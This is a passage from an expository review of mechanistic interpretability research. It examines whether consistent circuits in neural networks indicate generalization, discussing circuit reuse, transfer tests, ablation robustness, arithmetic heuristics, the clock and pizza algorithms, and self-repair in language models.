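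Addition is a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components of the addition circuit that were absent from the comparison circuit, the models lost 95 percent of their accuracy on addition but 25 percent on the other tasks. So coarse-grained analysis can reveal something task-specific once the shared components are excluded.

Sharing isn't necessarily a bad sign, since Li and Subramani suggest that a model may generalize partly because it applies the same retrieval operations in many contexts. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that name completion and a task about coloured objects share 78 percent of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. That could mean the two tasks share an algorithm, but the coarse circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, so sharing alone can't establish this. Stronger evidence would be much more overlap between related tasks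 than between unrelated ones, and more damage to a task from ablating a related task's circuit than an unrelated one's.

### Consistent before it is competent

Li and Subramani's pretraining results are worse for the inference from consistency to generalization. They examined OLMo-2-1B at ten checkpoints in a training run of about 4 trillion tokens, this time counting a component as part of the task circuit only if it appeared in at least 95 percent of the examples.

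Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Reuse on addition then stayed between 7 and 19 percent for the rest of the main training stage.

But for most of that stage, the model was close to chance on addition, both sets of science questions and the question about colours. Its accuracy on these tasks jumped only in the final stage, when it trained on curated data. It rose from 2 to 37 percent on addition and from 38 to 98 percent on colours. The model's parts were therefore most consistent when it couldn't do four of the six tasks.

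This raises the P(F | not G) term of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding a consistent mechanism in a model that does not generalize. The evidence comes from one small model, and the trend wasn't uniform, since reuse on the colour question rose to 30–33 percent when accuracy jumped. Still, an undertrained model may well send every input through the same few large blocks because it hasn't yet learned to treat the inputs differently.

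### Circuits that look specialized

The choice of discovery method mattered more than the choice of task. The importance scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave the same components correlated at only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the *same* task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. Experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a task doesn't have just one correct circuit, which makes this disagreement less worrying.

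In their copying task, the model must repeat the target word, which is the word that followed a sequence earlier in the prompt. The rule is the same whichever words appear. They matched the four frequency bands for word length and added a control that mixed the bands. Their search algorithm, ACDC, goes through a model's connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output.

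The resulting circuits looked specialized by word frequency. In all five Pythia models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were correct on 92.1 percent of prompts with common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were correct on 71.7 percent of prompts with rare words. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words.

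### Testing whether the differences matter

To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran *cross-condition transfer tests*, which score a circuit on inputs from conditions other than the one that produced it. They started with a core of connections that the search had selected in all five conditions, added one band's own connections, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

| Model | Core alone, as share of full circuit's accuracy | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
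|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The added connections helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones. If they handled rare words in particular, they should have helped much less with common ones. The same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points.

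The core also shows that a consistency requirement can be too strict. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections common to all five conditions reach only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy, while those that appear in at least three of the five reach nearly all of it. Keeping only the connections common to all five would therefore discard most of a mechanism that works in every band.

Repeated searches on the same band led to the same result. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run did just as well on another run's test prompts.

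Another experiment doesn't depend on the discovered circuits. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target word at least 94 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". Circuits did keep a small advantage on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced ablated activity with zeros, and they attribute it to their usual ablation method. That seems plausible, but zeros also left the three largest models close to chance, where a small advantage would be hard to see. The models also reached their answer later for rare words, at 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers instead of 61 to 72 percent.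 So the evidence is against separate circuits for rare words, but it doesn't rule out other effects of frequency.

The researchers repeated the transfer tests on subject–verb agreement. Circuits from different bands again differed in structure and transferred well. But the circuits for rare words were no longer systematically larger, and in four of the five models the asymmetry between rare and common words reversed. The most striking sign of specialization on the copying task was apparently specific to that task.

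### Why a search finds different circuits

The toy network that doubles numbers along two paths shows how this can happen. Suppose the search tests path A first. Deleting A changes nothing on familiar inputs, because path B still supplies the answer, so the search removes A. It then keeps B, because no other path is left to supply the answer. If the search had tested B first, it would have kept A. The two testing orders produce circuits with nothing in common, although the network is the same.

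In a real model, small differences in the prompts could change such choices. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one, can also make the results harder to interpret.

Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possible causes of variation between circuits: an unstable search, several subgraphs that are equally good summaries of one computation, and a model that contains several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two. To establish the third, researchers would have to ablate several circuits together and separately, which this study did not do.

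The same doubt applies to Sun's finding that Gemma-2-2B uses different circuits when the numbers in a sum are swapped. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Sun did not test whether these structural differences had functional consequences. The difference is probably real, since the swap also changed the model's accuracy. A more direct transfer test would keep only the connections that matter for one order and measure the model's accuracy on the other.

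### The 85-point gap

There are two common ways to score a circuit made of connections. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the connections the search selected. *Source-level* scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a head sends its output to 100 later components and the search selected one of those connections, source-level scoring keeps all 100.

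In Pythia-1.4b, switching from edge-level to source-level scoring raises the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 85 percentage points, from about 12 percent of prompts to about 97 percent. In the smallest model, the difference is 22 points.

The small core shared by every condition has a high source-level score, but most of that performance depends on connections that aren't in the core. A researcher who used only this score would wrongly conclude that the core explains nearly all of the behaviour. The units are again too coarse, but here this affects how well a circuit seems to work instead of how often its parts recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating the source-level score as an upper bound.

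### Two mechanisms that really do differ

A transfer test is useful only if it can detect when two mechanisms differ. The six small transformers that copy under one cue and use a memorized table under the other serve as the positive control. Copying depended on their attention heads and the table on their MLP blocks, so Bayat Makou and colleagues knew before the circuit search that the two mechanisms differed.

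Circuits from repeated runs on one rule overlapped by 0.79, but circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. More importantly, the connections specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other. The same procedure that found interchangeable circuits for rare and common words therefore found a clear difference where one existed.

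The control used four-layer models with two deliberately distinct rules, so it doesn't show that the tests would detect a subtler difference between mechanisms in a large language model. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions or between features inside each component. If the model used different features for rare and common words within the same heads, the transfer tests would probably miss it.

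### How many explanations fit one small network?

Researchers usually can't check how many other circuits would have done equally well, because a language model has too many to enumerate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

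They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

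One neuron in a similar network shows why there are so many interpretations. It is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. It computes "not both" if the threshold between "off" and "on" is low, and "neither" if the threshold is high. Both readings fit the data, but they lead to different accounts of what the later neurons do.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

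These counts overstate the difficulty in one respect, because a circuit qualified if it was sufficient by itself, even if the excluded parts also mattered. Many of the 85 circuits would probably fail stricter criteria that required the excluded parts to be irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues mention such criteria as a possible remedy, but they don't think choosing the sparsest circuit is enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

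For generalization, the number of possible explanations matters less than whether they agree on unfamiliar inputs. XOR has only four possible inputs, so every correct formula for it gives the same answers on all of them, and the network performs the same whichever one it implements. Language tasks are open-ended, so two accounts that fit the standard name-completion sentences equally well can still disagree on others, such as those in which both names occur twice. If a method can't distinguish between two such accounts, finding a small circuit that fits one of them is weak evidence that the model follows it.

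### Where a fact is, and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that changing something at a location and seeing if the behaviour changes doesn't confirm the location as well as one might expect.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. A model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activity in a few layers at a time. If this raises the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers carry the fact.

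Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single MLP layer. If editing works best where the fact is stored, the tracing effect at a layer should predict how well an edit there works. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

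ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

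They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, many layers could store a fact, but only some do. Tracing shows where information travels, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm a traced location, and a wrong prediction about where edits will work doesn't refute it.

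*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which editing a single attention head worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The paper concludes that the edit provides no support for localization, even though it looks like the strongest possible evidence that the behaviour resides in that head.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) finds that localization *can* help with editing if it identifies the right stage of the computation. Some components look up a fact, while others extract it and put it into the form the prompt requires. Methods that track effects on the output tend to find the extracting components. Edits to those components can fail when the question comes in another format, and further training can undo them. Edits to the lookup components were more robust.

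A component that converts answers into the required format would appear consistently on every prompt in that format, whether the answer came from a rule, a shortcut or memory. Varying the format can test whether the recurring component does anything more.

### Checks for a consistent mechanism

The two kinds of error call for different checks, and a claim of consistent localization should pass all of these:

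- **Several grains.** Researchers should report reuse for heads and blocks as well as for neurons or features, next to the figure that random selection would give. Had the Gemma results come with that baseline, nobody would read much into 90 percent reuse of its MLP blocks.
- **Repeated extraction.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches on fresh samples, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, keeping the connections that most runs select. A second discovery method is also worth the effort, given how little EAP-IG and RelP agree. This isn't cheap, as the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten hours each.
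- **Transfer across conditions.** If circuits from two conditions differ, each should face the other's inputs, with edge-level scoring, before anyone concludes that the model uses two mechanisms. Successful transfer between rare and common words doesn't show that the shared mechanism is a rule, though, because most shortcuts for copying would work equally well on both.
- **Specificity controls.** Ablating the circuit should hurt its own task more than ablating the circuits of other tasks does, including unrelated ones. A random set of the same size is too weak a comparison, because general-purpose parts will beat it easily.

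## Can redundant or differing implementations generalize as well?

Finding a mechanism that passed all of these checks would not test the requirement claim, which says that networks without such a mechanism cannot genuinely generalize. Small networks that do modular addition come close to a counterexample, at least when examined in fine detail. Evidence from image classifiers also points against the claim, while evidence from language models is mixed.

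### Removing units at random

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much image classifiers depend on individual units. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on data in which some labels were random. They then switched off units in random order and recorded accuracy on the training images. The networks that had memorized random labels were significantly more sensitive to losing units.

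Random labels are an artificial case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on correctly labeled CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in initial weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalized best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalized worst. Across another 192 networks, covering 96 combinations of training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

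Their explanation, like the argument from economy, starts from the principle that a network that memorizes needs a longer description than one that finds the structure in the data. The memorizing network should therefore use more of its capacity, and so more of its units, which makes a randomly chosen unit more likely to matter.

This looks like bad news for localization, since the networks that generalize best are the ones that depend least on any given unit. But the explanation is compatible with a small circuit, because removing units at random will often miss a small circuit. If an experimenter removes a random 10 percent of a large network's units, the chance that a procedure survives intact is roughly:

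| What the procedure needs | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 100 particular units | 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003% |
| 10 particular units | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% |
| Either of two separate sets of 10 units | 1 − (1 − 0.35)² ≈ 58% |

Compactness and duplication both make a network look robust, so this kind of experiment can't easily tell them apart. Later work by Maini and colleagues favours duplication. A small circuit should not survive the removal of its most important units, but answers for correctly labelled pictures survived about three times as many of these removals as answers for mislabelled ones. The result also suggests why memorizing networks are fragile. If each memory depends on a few units of its own, removing almost any unit will destroy some memories.

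Redundancy isn't a reliable sign of a general rule either. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network with enough capacity could withstand it by storing each memorized answer in several places. Training would then encourage just enough copies to survive the dropout rate. They tested this on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Networks trained on random labels and networks trained on correct ones both lost little accuracy until the experimenters had removed about as many units as dropout had during training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster.

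Batch normalization, a standard technique for rescaling a network's activity during training, also made networks consistently more robust to ablation. It reduced the number of units that respond mainly to one class of picture. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the more selective units tended to be less important (a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and the effect of ablation), even though they look like the obvious place to find a localized mechanism.

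All of this concerns whole networks that sort images into many classes, not the circuit for one narrow task. In those networks, though, heavy dependence on a few units is evidence against good generalization.

### Does a spare copy make a network more complex?

Sun's measure of circuit stability gives lower scores to models with duplicate mechanisms, on the grounds that duplicates make a model's description longer. Whether duplicates lengthen the description depends on what one counts toward its length.

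Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count only the parameters that affect what a network does. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. (They call such models "degenerate", which is a different sense from the one in biology.) In the simplest case, if a network has $N$ parameters and $N_{\text{free}}$ ways to vary them without changing the loss, its effective parameter count is

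$$N_{\text{eff}} = N - N_{\text{free}}$$

and the theory predicts that networks with a lower count generalize better.

One version of the toy network doubles positive numbers using two paths with one weight each, and outputs the larger of $ax$ and $bx$. It is correct whenever one weight is 2 and the other is 2 or less. That is one constraint on two weights, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, the same as it would be without the second path.

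This removes one theoretical reason to expect redundant networks to generalize worse, but gives no reason to expect them to generalize better, since the second weight could just as well be 0. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the theory applies straightforwardly only to networks at the lowest possible loss, and that its standard formulas assume unlimited data.

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, argue that there is an ideal amount of redundancy. They report that masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input, generalized best at an intermediate level of redundancy. But they define redundancy as statistical dependence between the dimensions of a representation, so the result is only weak evidence about duplicate circuits.

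### A rule that involves nearly every head

A network can also spread a computation over most of its parts without duplicating anything. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. A possible shortcut in the training data was to check whether the *largest* number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 6, the shortcut works because 14 and the sum, 36, are both even. If the last number is 7 instead, the sum is 37 and the shortcut fails.

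Among transformers with two layers and two heads per layer, none of 30 runs generalized when the shortcut was right half the time, but 23 of 30 did when it was right 90 percent of the time. A run counted as generalizing if, at any logged point, it got all 2,048 examples right in a test set where the shortcut always fails. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples the shortcut gets right contribute almost nothing to further training, so the exceptions dominate. By the end of training, the exceptions produced gradients about 17 times as large, on average, as the other examples did.

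At the point of generalization, 96 to 100 percent of the attention heads in the two-layer models met the criterion for a "robust" head. The criterion is lenient, which weakens this result as evidence against tying generalization to a few parts. A head qualifies if ablating it lowers accuracy both on examples where the shortcut works and on examples where it fails, and if patching its activity between the two kinds of example transfers performance in both directions. Any effect above zero counts. Chou and Hoang require an average patching score above 0.5 when they identify when the first robust head appears in a run, but not when they calculate the 96 to 100 percent.

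These models also have only two or four heads in total, so even nearly all of the heads is a small number. By the end of training, the share of robust heads had fallen to between 63 and 67 percent, as some runs lost the rule again.

A robust head does not guarantee success either. When the shortcut was right half the time, 23 of the 30 runs with two layers and two heads per layer formed at least one robust head, but none generalized. Comparing the share of heads that are robust in successful and failed runs, at the same stage of training, would be more informative.

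The heads in this study each seem to contribute something. A spare copy would fail the test, because removing it would leave accuracy unchanged. The successful models also appear to have lost much of the shortcut, whereas BERT kept its heuristic core. With the 90 percent shortcut and two heads per layer, runs that generalized ended with 22 percent of their attention on the largest number in a sample sequence, compared with 62 percent for runs that did not.

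### Addition by many partial rules

Different parts of a large language model may solve different problems, even in a task as uniform as arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and found similar results in three other models.

The mechanism is simple at a coarse level. Six attention heads and the MLP blocks account for 97 percent of the model's performance on addition. Three of these heads also belong to the circuits for subtraction, multiplication and division, where each copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the end of the prompt. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer.

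No single procedure is visible at the level of individual neurons. The 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers are enough for the model to answer correctly, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these 3,200 neurons to a simple pattern. Some respond when a number or the answer falls in a certain range, and others respond to a remainder, to particular digits, or to two equal numbers. For example, one neuron responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those answers. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

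No one rule identifies the answer, but several together can. In this simplified example for 226 − 68, the range rule is real, while the other two are invented rules of kinds that the researchers found. Each adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
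| 159 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To test whether the rules cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues ablated the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on the problems to which the ablated type applies. The model still answered many of these problems correctly because other rules supported the same answers, a kind of overlap that biologists call degeneracy.

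When the researchers instead ablated neurons from several of the rules that apply to a given problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

### How far do partial rules reach?

Each of these neurons applies a heuristic, but together they might still compute the sum. In the example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that satisfies the other two rules. If a model had enough rules to single out every answer up to 1,000, and all of them were reliable, it would correctly add pairs of numbers it had never seen. Within that range, it would give the same answers as a model that carries digits.

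The two would give different results beyond the range. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 15,158. Covering the answers up to 1,000 takes 34 ranges of that width, and covering those up to 100,000 takes 3,334, whereas the method children learn at school uses the same few steps for numbers of any length.

Nikankin and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they used only numbers that the model represents as a single token, which for Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000. They caution that models which split numbers into separate digits might work differently. Sums of small numbers are also common in text, so high accuracy on them isn't strong evidence of generalization.

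Even within this range, Llama 3 8B makes mistakes, and these seem to come more from unreliable rules than from missing ones. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model had solved with 50 it had got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but these neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they promoted the answer too weakly. Both the difference and the sample were small.

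Longer training led to a compact procedure in the grokking experiments, but it doesn't seem to replace this collection of heuristics with one. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of heuristic neurons develops gradually. At earlier checkpoints, the neurons from that set that were already present accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution.

A bag of heuristics can therefore cover a bounded range of problems fairly well, but there is no evidence yet that it extends to systematically different ones. This doesn't refute the requirement claim, but it weakens the probability claim when the mechanism is localized only coarsely, because the same six heads and MLP blocks could be active on every sum whether the blocks carried digits or applied hundreds of partial rules.

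### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a clearer case because researchers can write down what the networks compute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some appeared to use the trigonometric procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, and others used a different one. Zhong and colleagues call the first procedure the *clock* and the second the *pizza*.

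Both start by placing each number on a circle, at an angle of $\theta_a = w_k a$, now with $w_k = 2\pi k/59$. Where the clock adds the two angles, the pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b \\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2} \\ \sin\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

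The midpoint lies on a line at *half* the required angle, so the network still has to double it. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

This is exact at 0 and 45 degrees, while at 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. MLP neurons can easily compute absolute values, whereas the clock needs multiplication, for which it relies on attention. For one frequency, the two procedures give each candidate answer $c$ these scores:

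$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close enough that the signal almost vanishes.

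The network compensates by using several circles. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed has three main ones, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The extra factor at these frequencies depends on the difference between the two numbers:

| Difference a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

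On problems where one circle is nearly useless, another still gives a usable signal. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network solved 32.8 percent of all problems. With three circles it solved 91.4 percent, and adding three weaker ones brought it to 100 percent.

So the circle that provides most of the signal changes from problem to problem. If the circles have equal weight, it is the frequency 17 circle when the numbers differ by 10 and the frequency 3 circle when they differ by 2. The mechanism isn't consistent across inputs at the level of individual circles, but the network is right on every input. The scores from each isolated circle are further evidence that the network follows a rule, since the pizza formula accounts for about 99 percent of their variance (the clock formula accounts for about 75 percent).

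Someone who holds that generalization requires localization could reply that the mechanism is the whole set of circles, which is the same for every problem. That is a fair description, though a less detailed one. But if "localized" can describe everything a small network uses for its only task, the requirement has almost no content.

Zhong and colleagues could also influence which procedure a network learned by adjusting how much of its normal attention it could use. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza procedure and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock, though some apparently combined the two. All these runs reached 100 percent accuracy on the validation problems. Other networks arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves instead of circles and also reached 100 percent, though the researchers did not analyse these solutions in detail. Only about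 a third of the one-layer transformers used circles, and at most 12 percent of those with two to four layers did.

The task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible problems, and the validation problems come from the same table as the training ones. So it can't test whether clocks and pizzas would do equally well on new kinds of input.

### One algorithm or two?

Researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that they are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two have no common factor. If the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number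 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10.

A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Numbers that are close on one circle may be far apart on another, so combining several frequencies singles out the right answer. This works like the subtraction example, except that here the partial rules fit into a known algorithm.

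Their theory predicts that a network needs few frequencies. Suppose the frequencies are random and have equal weight, and the right answer should lead every rival by at least a quarter of its own score. For an even chance or better of achieving this with modulus $n$, it is enough to have

$$m > \frac{2 \ln n}{\ln(4\pi) - 1}$$

frequencies. That means 6 for a modulus of 59, 9 for 590 and 12 for 5,900. In the researchers' experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs alike.

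McCracken and colleagues also replaced the activity of first-layer neurons with simple sine waves, which left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings. Later layers in transformers needed more complicated waves. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about $n/2$ frequencies, far more than the handful in other networks, and this remains unexplained. McCracken and colleagues say these networks may learn something significantly different.

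Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They took a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined the input to the first layer of neurons for a single frequency. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that the pizza's midpoints would form, whereas a true clock would produce only the rim.

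The two kinds of network still produce different outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. The value was 0.85 for their clock and 0.17 for their pizza. The networks may therefore begin in the same way and diverge later.

Whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms or variants of one, networks that use either generalize equally well on this task. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar circuit in a second network therefore has no reason to expect that network to generalize worse.

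### A hundred copies of BERT

Similar networks can still generalize differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier that produces the final answer.

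On ordinary examples the copies performed almost identically. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. But when McCoy and colleagues swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The copies differed widely only on examples of this general type, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first, and were reasonably consistent on the other five categories of test sentence.

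These results are purely behavioural, but there is some evidence of an internal difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies lie in two low-error regions of weight space, one containing those that did relatively well on the rearranged sentences and the other containing those that relied on shared words. A gradual move between the regions passes through weights that perform worse.

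A circuit study of one copy might therefore not apply to the rest. If a researcher found a mechanism for handling rearranged sentences in the best copy, the other 99 might not have it, even though all the copies had the same architecture and training data and scored almost the same on ordinary examples.

### When do two models have the same circuit?

To compare mechanisms across models, researchers need some way to decide whether two circuits are the same, since the numbering of heads is no guide. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five kinds of correspondence:

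- **Functional:** ablating each circuit changes behaviour in the same way.
- **Developmental:** the circuits appear at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they occur in similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth.
- **Relational:** they have similar internal structure and similar connections to other components.
- **Configurational:** they are alike in deeper properties, such as their relative position in weight space.

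Two circuits can match in some of these respects and differ in others. Clock and pizza networks both add correctly, but may differ in how their parts work together. Whether two models seem equivalent can also depend on the test sentences. Two copies of BERT might look functionally equivalent on ordinary sentences but very different on rearranged ones. Trott considers functional correspondence the most important of the five. That seems right for questions about generalization, provided the comparison includes unfamiliar inputs.

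*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) applies the framework to one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, an attention head that attends to the previous token. It covers Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. Models of the same size developed these heads at very similar times. The timing was also fairly similar across sizes, although larger models developed the heads earlier and faster, and their strongest heads attended to the previous token more consistently.

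This gives some reason to hope that findings from one model will apply to another. Trott adds that induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, also appear reliably across models, at roughly similar times and relative depths. But the new measurements show only where the heads attend, not how removing them would affect the model's answers.

A previous-token head is also such a basic part that very different procedures can use it, including the shortcut in BERT's heuristic core.

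## What does self-repair reveal about where a computation happens?

A language model can contain more than one way of producing an answer, and often this shows only when a researcher removes part of the model. Later components then make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. The components that do a job in the intact model may therefore not be the only ones able to do it. Self-repair does not establish that the replacements follow the same rule, and researchers have recently argued that some components that appear to be replacements are not.

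### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known early case of self-repair is in the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, where three name mover heads do most of the copying. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the model's margin (its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one) fell by only about 5 percent. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, had started to contribute instead. Only four of the eight closely resembled the original name movers, and some of the others copied different names. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training had produced the backups.

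McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They took a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, and gave it 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then added to the score of the model's original top answer.

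Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. The effect is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Ablations in the middle layers produced the strongest response, which restored about 70 percent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the response.

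But at that depth the response came almost entirely from MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top answer and now lowered it less, rather than from attention layers taking over. So the first large study of self-repair had already found two different processes, and much of the later debate is about how to distinguish them.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two quantities. A head's *direct effect* (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the final score of the correct next token, without passing through any later component. The other quantity is the total change in that score when they ablate the head. Scores are in units called logits, so

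$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

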